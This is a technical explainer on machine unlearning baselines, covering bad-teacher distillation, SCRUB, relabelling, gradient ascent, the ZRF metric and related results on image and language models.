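# Unlearning by distillation, impair-and-repair and pruning: how the standard baselines work and where they fail

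## What does it mean to remove information from a trained network?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data, or a chosen ability, from a trained neural network. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a single training example. An unlearning method therefore has to change the weights so that the network loses the chosen influence or ability but keeps the rest of what it learned. The field grew out of privacy law, and more recently researchers have used the same methods to try to remove dangerous skills from language models.

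In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) tried to make a network that names people in photographs forget one celebrity at a time, using 17,534 pictures of 105 celebrities. Before unlearning, the network correctly named the celebrity to be forgotten in 97.84% of that person's pictures, averaged over five people. When they trained a second network from scratch without the person's pictures, it never named that person correctly.

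Deleting the photographs from a company's disk leaves the first network's weights unchanged. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) describe two attacks that exploit this. In model inversion, an attacker starts from a blank or noisy image and adjusts it until the network classifies it as the target class with high confidence, which can yield a recognisable likeness of the class. In membership inference, the attacker uses the network's outputs to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. Against an ordinary image classifier, their membership attack correctly identified 97% of the training examples it targeted. They argue that a company whose model leaks may be in breach of Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation, the "right to be forgotten", even after it has erased the files.

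The safe approach is to discard the network and train a new one without the data. This is practical for the small image classifiers in these experiments. Foster and colleagues needed about half an hour on one graphics card to retrain a 100-class network, compared with two minutes for their own unlearning method. But each new deletion request would require another full run, and for a large language model even a single run is impractical for most purposes.

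### The reference answer, exact and approximate

The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is all the data on which the network must keep working. The original model is the trained network before unlearning. The retrained model is trained from scratch without the forget set, and is the standard against which unlearning is judged.

Cao and Yang first formalised this ideal, according to *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026). A careful statement has to allow for chance. Starting weights and the order of examples vary between runs, so retraining yields a spread of possible networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, accordingly define exact unlearning as equality between two distributions:

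$$P\big(U(D, D_f, A(D))\big) = P\big(A(D \setminus D_f)\big)$$

Here *D* is the full training set, *D_f* the forget set, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. The best-known exact method, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so deleting data only requires retraining the model for the shard that held it. SISA requires a special architecture and stored intermediate models, which *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes as a standing drawback of exact methods. It does not work on a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

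Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close. One common version uses two numbers, ε and δ, from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. For any set of networks, the chance that unlearning produces a member of the set may be at most *e^ε* times the chance that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning. Distillation from a poor teacher, impair-and-repair and dampening are all approximate, and none comes with a proven bound of this kind. Foster and colleagues concede that neither their own method nor any of the rivals they benchmarked offers a mathematical guarantee.

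Closeness to the retrained model is not enough either. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) note that anyone can satisfy a definition of this kind by adding so much random noise to the weights of both networks that the two become indistinguishable and useless. Their method therefore minimises the sum of the error on the retain set and the remaining distance from a network never trained on the data to be removed. Nearly every method in this field makes a similar trade-off.

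Whether the retrained model should be the standard for unlearning is also open to question. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents attacks on definitions that perfect retraining satisfies, and argues that the relationship between deletion and privacy is not straightforward. Almost all the experiments still use retraining as the standard, but it shows only what the network would have been without the data, not whether anyone's privacy is safe.

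### Four things one might remove

The target may be a whole class, a sub-class, a handful of random examples or a skill. The right score on the forget set differs greatly across the first three, which are image targets. The figures below are from Foster and colleagues, who used ResNet18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights.

| Forget set | Original model's accuracy on it | Retrained model's accuracy on it |
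|---|---|---|
| One person out of 105 | 97.84% | 0.00% |
| Class: rockets, in a 100-class network | 80.90% | 0.00% |
| Sub-class: rockets, under the label "vehicles" | 79.34% | 10.74% |
| Sub-class: sea, under the label "natural scenes" | 96.27% | 91.47% |
| 100 random images, in a 10-class network | 95.30% | 94.10% |

A model retrained without any pictures labelled "rocket" scores zero on rockets, because training never rewards it for giving that answer and it learns not to. When random examples are removed instead, thousands of similar pictures with the same labels remain, so the retrained model gets most of the missing images right, as it would with new photographs. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, removed half of one class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their retrained model still recognised about 90.5% of the missing images, close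 to its 93.3% on pictures that no model had trained on. When they removed the whole class, the figure fell to zero.

Sub-classes fall anywhere in between, depending on the company they keep. Rockets look little like the other vehicles, so a network that never trained on one seldom files it correctly. Sea looks a good deal like other landscapes. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, ran the same kind of test and got 3% for rockets, 83% for sea and 82% for babies under the label "people", where boys, girls, men and women stay in the training data. (The gap between their 3% and the 10.74% in the table is a reminder that the reference itself moves with the training recipe.)

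Driving forget accuracy to zero is therefore often the wrong aim. Chundawat and colleagues give the example of a network that must forget Boeing aircraft but keep other aeroplanes. A network never trained on Boeings would still classify most of them as aeroplanes. A network that consistently classifies them as mushrooms must still recognise Boeings, and an attacker can tell from the odd labels where to look. Researchers call this the Streisand effect.

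Removing a skill from a language model requires a different kind of forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and then tried to remove the Korean. In a second experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Because they had assembled the training data, they could also train a model without the unwanted part. With a commercial model and a skill such as weapons chemistry, no one can list every document that contributed to the skill, so the forget set is a sample of text that illustrates it, and there is usually no retrained model to compare with.

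### Two goals under one name

That difference reflects two purposes. The goal for privacy is to match the retrained model, while the goal for safety is to make a capability hard to recover, whatever its origin. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the first and call the second suppression, editing or alignment, depending on the method. They class WMDP, a widely used benchmark of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as a test of capability suppression because it does not require deleting a defined set of data.

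Meeting one of these goals does not guarantee meeting the other. A language model retrained without a set of documents may still answer some questions about them partly correctly from general knowledge. A model that refuses every such question will score as more forgetful but resemble the retrained model less. Conversely, if a retrained model can still work out a dangerous procedure from harmless chemistry, matching that model fully satisfies the privacy criterion but leaves the safety problem unsolved. Yoon and colleagues also describe a company that must remove mathematical reasoning examples it had no right to use. If the model fails on those exact problems but keeps the general reasoning ability they taught, the failure is weak evidence that the examples' influence has been removed.

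Their complaint about mixed-up evaluations seems right, but the vocabulary is unlikely to change. Lee and colleagues also note that researchers often apply similar methods in both settings. The practical course is to check which of the two goals the experimenters measured for each result.

### Distillation and the four measurements

Several of the methods rest on distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. A classifier's output for a picture is a list of probabilities, one per class. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

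$$\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) = \sum_i t_i \log \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

where *t_i* and *s_i* are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class *i*. The sum is zero when the two lists agree and grows as the student assigns little probability to answers the teacher favours. If the teacher gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", a student that splits its answer evenly has a divergence of about 0.37, and one with the two figures swapped has about 1.76. Training nudges the student's weights to bring the number down, over many examples. Nothing requires the teacher to be any good, and one family of unlearning methods uses an incompetent teacher on the forget set.

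Retained accuracy is the share of correct answers on the retain set, and forget accuracy is the share on the forget set. Some papers instead report the error rate on the forget set, which Hsu and colleagues call "unlearning accuracy".

In research, a membership inference attack is usually a small classifier trained to distinguish a network's training examples from unseen ones using the network's outputs. Researchers then apply the classifier to the forget set. Foster and colleagues report the share of the forget set that the attack flags as training data, so a high number is bad. Hsu and colleagues report the share it does not flag, so a high number may be good.

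Relearn time is the number of epochs (passes through the forget set) that the unlearned model needs to recover its old performance. Hsu and colleagues count epochs until the unlearned model's loss, the error measure that training minimises, is within 5% of the original model's. A quick recovery suggests that the information was still in the weights.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading test of whether a network has forgotten something. Golatkar and colleagues tested a method they call hiding, which deletes the forgotten class from the network's final layer and leaves every other weight unchanged. On a network trained to recognize ten celebrities' faces, hiding matched the retrained model's accuracy on both the removed person and the remaining nine, even though the layers below still held everything the network had learned about the removed person's face.

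### Three simple baselines

New methods usually have to beat three older and cruder ones. All of them start from the original model and simply continue training.

Fine-tuning on the retain set is the mildest method. The network keeps training without the forget set, in the hope that it will lose what it learned from that data. Reported results vary widely, so a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the training settings. Graves and colleagues found about 40% accuracy on the removed class after ten epochs, on a 100-class task. Hsu and colleagues also ran ten epochs, on CIFAR-10, and the network still recognised 99.9% of the removed class. Foster and colleagues got forget accuracy down to 0% on rockets in five epochs, while retained accuracy fell from 76% to 64%. Larger training steps probably explain part of the variation, since they overwrite more of everything, though in the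 face network the same treatment left only 4% forget accuracy and did no harm to the other faces.

Gradient ascent on the forget set is more aggressive. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the examples to be forgotten, the opposite of ordinary training. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and will keep damaging the network. Hsu and colleagues used very small steps and at most three epochs. Even so, when the target was half a class, forget accuracy dropped to about 39%, compared with 90.5% for the retrained model, and accuracy on new pictures fell to 86%, compared with 93.3%. A common refinement also lowers the loss on the retain set, which raised the two figures to 86% and 92% in the same test.

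Random relabelling gives every example in the forget set a randomly chosen wrong label and then trains on the altered data. Graves et al. introduced it as "unlearning". They used "amnesiac unlearning" for a second technique, which records the weight changes from each batch during the original training and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained the sensitive data. The word "amnesiac" has remained in use for the relabelling since later papers, including those by Foster et al. and Chundawat et al., applied it that way.

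Relabelling does well on accuracy measures when the forget set is a whole class. In the face network, it reduced forget accuracy to zero and left accuracy on the other faces at 99.99%. On 100 random CIFAR-10 images, the network forgot too much, with forget accuracy of 59% compared with 94% for the retrained model. This happens because a wrong label puts all the probability on one false answer, and the network learns that answer even for images it could otherwise have classified using what it learned from other images. An incompetent teacher gives a softer target that spreads the probability over all the classes.

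## How does a deliberately poor teacher make a network forget?

The method of Chundawat and colleagues uses three networks. The competent teacher is the original model, the incompetent teacher is an untrained network with random weights, and the student starts as a copy of the original model. Only the student's weights change. The student learns to match the competent teacher's probabilities on retained examples and the incompetent teacher's on the forget set.

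A single loss covers both cases:

$$L(x, l) = (1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is an example, *S* the student, *T_s* the competent ("smart") teacher and *T_d* the incompetent ("dumb") one. The switch *l* is 1 if the example belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is always zero. The loss does not use the example's true class. The student trains for one epoch on the whole forget set mixed with a random 30% of the retain set.

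### One picture through the loss

Take a network with three classes and a picture from the forget set, to which the student gives the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Suppose the incompetent teacher spreads its answer evenly, a third to each class. The divergence is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{0.333}{0.90} + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{0.333}{0.05} \approx 0.93$$

Training acts on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For this loss, the slope with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or about (0.57, −0.28, −0.28) across the three classes. Training moves against the slope, so the favoured class's logit falls and the other two rise equally. A step of size one directly on the logits would bring the student's probabilities to about (0.79, 0.10, 0.10). The slope shrinks as the student nears the even split and is zero there.

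For the same picture, the cruder method of random relabelling would give a slope of (0.90, −0.95, 0.05) if it drew the second class as the false label. Gradient ascent, the other cruder method, starts with a smaller slope of (0.10, −0.05, −0.05), but its push on the first class grows towards 1 as that class's probability falls, whereas the push from a teacher that gives every class equal probability fades.

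In a real network, an update can't change three logits for one picture without affecting others. It changes weights that every picture passes through, and the features that identify a rocket also help identify towers and bottles. Without retained examples, the easiest way for the student to satisfy the loss would be to give vague answers to everything. The retained examples prevent this, but they have no effect at the first step, when the student and the competent teacher are the same network and their outputs agree. Once the forget examples have changed the student, its outputs on retained pictures differ from the teacher's, and the first term of the loss begins to reduce that difference. This only preserves the parts of the network's behaviour that the 30% sample happens to exercise.

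*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) helps show what else the forget examples disturb. It splits the divergence into two parts, one for how much probability goes to the forgotten class and one for how the rest is divided among the other classes. The paper uses this split to criticise relabelling, but it also applies to a random teacher. If the student had started at (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the divergence would be 1.27, of which 0.34 comes from the second part. That 0.34 is the penalty for rating the second class more likely than the third. Training the student to match the random teacher flattens such rankings, which carry information about how the retained classes resemble one another.

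*RULER* (2026) tested a variant that drops the competent teacher and trains on the true labels of the retained data instead. In experiments with small networks on tabular records, this variant passed the tests based on the network's outputs at all three sizes of forget set.

### How close the student comes to the retrained model

For their main test, Chundawat and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, into 20 broader classes of five sub-classes each, then made the network forget one sub-class. They also tested forgetting whole classes, and individual records from a medical dataset used to train a small network to detect epileptic seizures.

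| Forget set | Forget accuracy: original | retrained | unlearned | Retained accuracy: original | retrained | unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, under "vehicles" | 82 | 3 | 2 | 85.78 | 85.79 | 85.05 |
| Babies, under "people" | 93 | 82 | 77 | 85.67 | 85.73 | 85.18 |
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 81.01 | 0 | 4.22 | 77.86 | 78.32 | 78.46 |
| 20 classes of CIFAR-100 | 82.84 | 0 | 3.90 | 77.84 | 79.73 | 77.78 |
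| 50 seizure records | 98 | 70 | 74 | 71.91 | 72.26 | 82.69 |

The four image rows are for ResNet18. With a vision transformer, a larger and more recent kind of image network, the unlearned model still recognised 17% of rockets, while the retrained one recognised 9%. The sub-class scores are all whole numbers, which suggests they come from CIFAR-100's 100 test pictures per class. If so, the difference between 2% and 3% on rockets is one picture.

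If the student had fully learned to copy an even-handed teacher on the baby images, it would have labelled about 5% of them as people. It still labels 77% as people, because the retained sample includes other people and training stops after one epoch, before the forget examples can outweigh them. The close match with the retrained model's 82% therefore comes from a balance between the retained and forget examples, since no term in the loss targets that rate.

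An ablation on a different dataset shows how much this balance depends on the settings. The model was trained to recognise six activities, such as walking, from the phone sensors of 30 people, and the researchers then removed one person's data. Other people walk in much the same way, so the retrained model still classified 99.13% of that person's records correctly. With 10% of the retain set and one epoch, forget accuracy stayed at 100%. With the full retain set and five epochs, it fell to 89.91%, well below the retrained model's accuracy. More retained data led to more forgetting, probably because a larger sample means more weight updates in each epoch. Someone without a retrained model for comparison would not know where between these settings to stop.

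Retained accuracy also needs a closer look than the table allows. On the seizure data it rose to 82.69%, ten points above both the original and the retrained model. The improvement is welcome, but a network trained without those 50 records would not have shown it. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that an average over the whole retain set can hide damage to the retained examples most like the forget set. When the forget set is the rocket sub-class, those examples are the four other kinds of vehicle under the same label, about 4% of the retained pictures. Average retained accuracy fell by 0.73 points in that case. If the whole loss came from those four kinds, their accuracy fell by about 18 points, and the published average cannot rule that out.

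Chundawat and colleagues ran the sub-class test five times, saw no significant variation and reported single runs from then on. *LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) got much less consistent results when it compared the method with its own on removing a random 10% of the training data. With a vision transformer, accuracy on the retained data was modestly lower than the retrained model's, at 97% against 100% on CIFAR-10 and 91% against 96% on CIFAR-100. With ResNet18 the drop was severe, to 71% against 99% on CIFAR-10 and 28% against 94% on CIFAR-100. Some of this drop must come from the set-up, since plain fine-tuning also left ResNet18 at only 41% on CIFAR-100.

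They also tested the method on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. The network had to forget 5,000 pictures, and the method had access to only 45,000 of the rest. Retained accuracy fell from 94% to 77%, with a standard deviation of 21 points over three runs. The method usually works but sometimes severely damages the network, which makes it hard to use when each deletion request gets one attempt.

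The claim about speed is better supported, although a second study measured a smaller gain. Chundawat and colleagues report that the method is about 70 times faster than retraining. To remove one class from CIFAR-10, the student processes 5,000 pictures to forget and 13,500 to keep. Retraining for 30 epochs, for example, would process 1.35 million pictures, or 73 times as many, so the ratio depends mostly on how long the retraining takes. Spartalis and colleagues ran the method for three epochs on the vision transformer and ten on ResNet18, and found it about 7 to 25 times faster than retraining.

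### Cheaper teachers and partly trained ones

An incompetent teacher needs no knowledge, so it need not be a large network. Chundawat and colleagues trained a ResNet34 student with three such teachers: a random ResNet34, a shallower random ResNet18, and a few lines of code that gave every class equal probability plus some noise. Forget accuracy on rockets was 1%, 15% and 5% respectively, against 4% for the retrained model. On mushrooms, a subclass of "vegetables", it was 5%, 1% and 11%, against 2%. Retained accuracy stayed within about a point of the original, except with the noise generator on mushrooms, where it fell by three points.

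They call the change in performance negligible. That is fair for retained accuracy in most of these runs, but results on the forget set range from 1% to 15%, a wider spread than the gap between many competing methods.

One possible cause is that an untrained network may favour one class. Chundawat and colleagues assume that, with ten classes, it gives each a probability of 10%. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that a deep network's structure can make it assign every input to the same class before any training. The effect depends on choices such as the activation function, depth and data preprocessing. The probabilities can still look nearly even, because the favoured class needs only a slight lead to be chosen every time. But a student that copies such a teacher also learns its bias, and the method becomes a mild form of relabelling in which all the false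 labels are the same. If the random ResNet18 happened to favour "vehicles", that would account for the 15% on rockets and the 1% on mushrooms.

Writing the even split down directly removes this problem, and researchers working on language models have done so. A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the idea of matching a randomly initialised model on the forget set, then replaces that model with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The divergence in this version runs from the student to the target, the reverse of the order above, and it simplifies to

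$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U) = \log K - H(P)$$

where *P* is the student's distribution, *U* the uniform one, *K* the number of tokens and *H* the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Copying an ignorant teacher thus becomes the same thing as making the student as uncertain as possible.

The student never quite reaches perfect uncertainty over a vocabulary of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. *BLADE* (2026) argues that the loss keeps pushing predictions that are already almost uniform, which disturbs internal features that the model also uses for the retained text. The paper's method clamps the loss, setting a token's contribution to zero once its entropy passes a fixed fraction of the maximum. The same objection applies to the image version, where the push weakens near the target but continues.

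A partly trained teacher, unlike a random one, supplies some knowledge. Chundawat and colleagues trained a new network for two epochs on half of the retain set and used it in place of the random teacher. Its training data did not include the class to be forgotten, so it learned to give that class almost no probability, as the retrained model does. When they removed one class of CIFAR-10 from ResNet18, forget accuracy fell from 4.22% with the random teacher to 0% with the partly trained one, the same as the retrained model. In AllCNN, a smaller image network, forget accuracy fell from 9.16% to 0.5%, and retained accuracy rose from 81.74% to 83.76%, compared with 85.90% for the retrained model.

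The benefit is less clear when forgetting sub-classes with a teacher trained for a single epoch. On rockets, the accuracies did not change, but the average divergence between the student's output probabilities and the retrained model's fell from 0.04 to 0.02. On mushrooms, both accuracies moved closer to the retrained model's, but the divergence rose from 0.04 to 0.08. The paper's discussion cites the rocket result in suggesting that partly trained teachers may give an output distribution closer to the retrained model's.

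The extra training cuts the speed advantage from about 70 times to about 20, but the teacher appears not to need much training. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses a related method in which the teacher trains on a selected "support set" until it reaches a chosen accuracy on that set. Varying the chosen accuracy from 30% to 99% made little difference to the unlearned model.

### The ZRF score

Chundawat and colleagues also wanted a measure that works without a retrained model. Their zero retrain forgetting score, or ZRF, compares the unlearned model with a random network instead:

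$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f} \mathrm{JS}\big(M(x_i),\, T_d(x_i)\big)$$

*M* is the model under test, and *n_f* is the number of examples in the forget set. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL. It is the mean of two KL divergences, one for each list of probabilities, measured from the average of the two lists.

According to the paper, the score is 1 when the model guesses at random on the forget set and 0 when it almost always gives one wrong answer, but the formula does not give 0 in the second case. Suppose a ten-class model puts all its probability on one class and the random teacher puts 0.1 on each. Their average has 0.55 on the favoured class and 0.05 on each of the others. With natural logarithms, the two KL divergences are 0.60 and 0.45, their mean is 0.53, and the score is 0.47. With base-2 logarithms, the score is 0.24. Natural logarithms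 keep the score from going below 0.31 for any pair of models. With base-2 logarithms it could reach 0, but only if the teacher gave no probability to the model's answer, and the random teacher gives every class the same probability.

The published scores are also hard to reconcile with this scale. For rockets, the original model scored 0.87 before any unlearning. With natural logarithms, a fully confident model in a 20-class task should score about 0.41 against a teacher that gives every class equal probability. To score 0.87, the original model would have to give its top class less than half of the probability on average, which seems low for a network that classified 82% of the rocket pictures correctly. Either its predictions were unusually uncertain or the reported numbers do not follow the printed formula exactly.

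ZRF has another problem as a test of this method, because it measures how well the student matches a random teacher on the forget set, which is what the student trains to do. A high score mostly confirms that the training worked as intended.

Chundawat and colleagues write that the ideal score is the one a retrained model would get, not 1. When there is no retrained model, they suggest using the model's score on unseen test data instead. By that standard their method overshoots. On rockets, the unlearned model scores 0.99 and the retrained model 0.93, so the unlearned model moved twice as far from the original's 0.87 as it should have. Forget accuracy doesn't reveal this, because it is nearly the same for both models (2% against 3%). The retrained model has never seen a rocket, but its predictions still reflect which other classes rockets resemble, and the unlearned model has been trained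 to remove almost all of that information from its predictions.

Later papers do not always include the caveat. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* (2024) treats values closer to 1 as a sign of effective forgetting, which would reward this overshoot.

Matching the retrained model's ZRF score can still lead to the wrong choice of model, because two models can be equally far from a random network and still be far from each other. In the activity data the retrained model scored 0.72, and Chundawat and colleagues recommend the setting that matched it: 30% of the retain set, two epochs and a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.001. Forget accuracy there was 93.95%, against the retrained model's 99.13%, and the divergence between the two models' outputs was 0.03. The lightest setting, with 10% of the retain set and one epoch,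 scored only 0.62 on ZRF, but its forget accuracy of 100% was closer to the retrained model's, and its divergence of 0.01 was the lowest of all the combinations of data and epochs they tried.

Spartalis and colleagues similarly object that the best ZRF value depends on the model, the dataset and the forget set, so every use requires a second calculation to establish a reference. Their alternative metric compares the unlearned model's average output for each class in the forget set with the original model's average output for that class on unseen data. Its best value is always zero. Across their experiments, it had a correlation of 0.92 with the divergence from a retrained model, but it requires unseen images similar to the forgotten ones.

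ZRF is still used in modified forms. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) adapts it to speech generators that must stop imitating a particular person. These systems should still speak clearly, and only the identity of the voice should become unpredictable, so a random network is not a useful reference. The adapted score instead uses randomly generated speakers and a speaker-verification network to measure randomness in the voice's identity alone.

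## What changes when the teacher is better than random?

When similar examples remain in the training data, the retrained model can still make sensible guesses about the removed ones, so a student that copies random answers won't match it. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) tested this by removing ten pictures of one class from a 100-class network, repeating the experiment ten times. The retrained model misclassified 19% of the removed pictures. A student that copied a random teacher misclassified 66% after one epoch and 96% after ten, so more training moved it further from the retrained model.

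The excess errors also made the pictures easier to detect. A membership inference attack distinguished the ten pictures from unseen ones with 77% accuracy against the ten-epoch student, compared with 58% against the original model. The attack's score is noisy with so few pictures, but the increase is consistent with the Streisand effect.

Some of the overshoot may come from tuning. No public code existed for the two-teacher method, so Kurmanji and colleagues wrote their own version. They chose settings that raised forget error as high as possible without harming performance on the retain set. With a different network and 100 pictures removed from CIFAR-10, their version barely forgot them. It misclassified 1.67% of the pictures, while the retrained model misclassified 26.67%.

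The alternatives to a random teacher give the student a more informative signal on the forget set. This signal can be an answer to move away from, the output of an earlier version of the model, a refusal, or an estimate of what the retrained model would have produced.

### Moving away from the original model

SCRUB, the method that Kurmanji and colleagues propose, has a single teacher, the original model. The student starts as a copy of it, then learns to agree with it on retained examples and to disagree with it on the forget set. If *d(x)* is the KL divergence between teacher and student on example *x*, the objective is

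$$\min_S\; \frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \ell(S(x), y) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} d(x)$$

*D_r* and *D_f* are the retain and forget sets, *N_r* and *N_f* their sizes, *ℓ* the ordinary classification loss against the true label *y*, and *α* and *γ* adjustable weights. The minus sign means training increases the divergence on the forget set.

Suppose the teacher gives a forget picture the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The student begins with the same answer, so the divergence and its slope are both zero, and the last term doesn't change the student. Something else has to separate the two networks. Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, would be enough. Once the student has drifted to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the last term lowers the first class further and raises the second. The objective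 doesn't specify where the student should end up, and the divergence can grow without limit, as the loss does in gradient ascent. A later variant, *f-SCRUB*, replaces KL with other f-divergences, the wider family it belongs to. Some of these, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, have a maximum, which would at least cap the reward for moving away from the teacher.

Optimising all the terms together made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between an epoch on the forget set, which increases the divergence, and an epoch on the retain set, which reduces the other two terms. After a few rounds, training may finish with extra epochs on the retain set alone. Removing a class from CIFAR-10 took two or three epochs on the forget set and three or four on the retain set. Training only on the forget set sharply reduced retained accuracy, and with too few forget epochs the forget error fell again.

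SCRUB does best where high error on the forget set is the right aim. In one test, the researchers swapped the labels of 50 pictures from each of two classes, trained a small network on the data, and used the mislabelled pictures as the forget set. The original model misclassified 56% of the test pictures from those two classes. SCRUB reduced this to 19%, slightly better than the retrained model's 24%, while the student with a random teacher still misclassified 47%.

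For privacy, SCRUB needs a way to avoid forgetting too much, and Kurmanji and colleagues add a rewind step:

1. Set aside held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, for instance from the same class.
2. Run SCRUB as usual and save the weights after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the held-out examples, as an estimate of how often a network that never saw the forget set would get it wrong.
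4. Go back to the saved weights whose forget error is closest to that figure.

On 100 pictures from one CIFAR-10 class, plain SCRUB reached a forget error of 72%, compared with 29% for the retrained model. The attack succeeded 78% of the time, up from 65% against the original model, so unlearning had made privacy worse. Rewinding reduced the attack's success rate to 59%, close to the 54% for the retrained model. Forget error fell to 19%, which was too low on average, and varied by about 15 points over three runs. Saving the weights only once per epoch leaves few stopping points. Rewinding also can't help when the final forget error is already too low.

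A much stronger attack, in which the attacker knew the unlearning method and used 256 comparison models, still found traces of the forgotten data. It scored 0.92 against the original model and 0.72 to 0.74 against SCRUB, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Two teachers for a language model

*MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Savelli, Munis et al., 2025) applies the two-teacher method to LUME, a benchmark for language models. The model has to forget some texts of three kinds: invented stories, invented biographies with fake phone numbers and addresses, and real documents from its training data. A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text, so the paper averages the KL divergence over all positions.

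The competent teacher was OLMo-1B, a small open language model, fine-tuned on the benchmark. The incompetent teacher was either a random generator or OLMo-1B before fine-tuning. The earlier model looks like a much better choice, since it produces fluent text and was never trained on the invented people. It had been trained on the real documents, though, so it could not teach the student to forget those. The experiments also tested whether to mix the forget and retain examples or train on the whole forget set first.

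| Model | Retain set reproduced | Forget set not reproduced | Resistance to attack | MMLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.991 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.265 | 0.088 |
| Random teacher, mixed | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.234 | 0.406 |
| Random teacher, forget set first | 0.020 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.229 | 0.363 |
| Earlier model, mixed | 0.06 | 0.930 | 0.462 | 0.255 | 0.239 |
| Earlier model, forget set first | 0.025 | 0.973 | 0.832 | 0.246 | 0.359 |
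| Gradient ascent | 0.029 | 0.968 | 0.885 | 0.229 | 0.371 |

Higher is better in every column. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

The variant with the best total could no longer reproduce anything from the retain set. The total doesn't reflect this loss, because in every row of the table it equals a third of the sum of the attack and MMLU scores, which means the scores for reproducing text contributed nothing. MMLU could not show much damage either, since the original model scored only 0.265 and guessing among four options gives 0.25.

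Using the earlier model as the teacher did not prevent the collapse, so the random target cannot fully explain it. The learning rate was ten times the one used for gradient ascent and the other baselines, which may have been too high for the retained examples to prevent the collapse. Savelli and colleagues conclude that mixed training consistently works better. The totals support this for the random teacher, but mixed training does worse when the earlier model is the teacher.

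### Prompting the model to act ignorant

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses a prompted model as the teacher, so the teacher needs no training. An instruction before each question tells the model that it has unlearned the Harry Potter books and should respond as though it had never known them. The student starts with the same weights but receives only the question, and it learns to produce the teacher's output.

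For a question *x* and an instruction *c*, the loss is

$$\sum_{i \in C_K} h\big(g_S^i(x),\; g_T^i(c \oplus x)\big)$$

where *g* is the logit that student or teacher gives to token *i*, and *C_K* contains the *K* tokens with the highest teacher logits, normally 1,000. The function *h* is the Huber loss, which squares small differences but grows only in proportion to large ones. The comparison concerns just the first token of the answer. Once the model has begun with "Unfortunately", the rest of a refusal tends to follow. Retained questions go through the same loss with the same instruction, on the assumption that an instruction about Harry Potter leaves other answers alone.

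Zhong and colleagues restrict the loss to the top logits because most tokens in a large vocabulary have no realistic chance of appearing, and matching their tiny probabilities adds noise. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on 100 questions about the books and 100 retained items. This came to about 2,200 tokens in total, compared with about 1.44 million in the books.

The table reports ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the correct ones on a scale of 0 to 100.

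| Model | Forget, 100 questions | Forget, 500 questions | Retained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.13 | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
| Original with the instruction (the teacher) | 2.18 | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 |
| DUET | 4.27 | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |
| DUET without retained questions | 3.50 | 4.52 | 69.31 | 55.17 |
| DUET with full-vocabulary KL on retained questions | 4.53 | 6.16 | 69.54 | 57.53 |
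| DUET, teacher told to answer no questions | 15.65 | 25.59 | 50.54 | 60.87 |
| DUET, teacher told to shorten its answers | 28.43 | 27.58 | 83.50 | 61.45 |
| Fine-tuning on written refusals | 31.02 | 37.75 | 75.32 | 60.48 |

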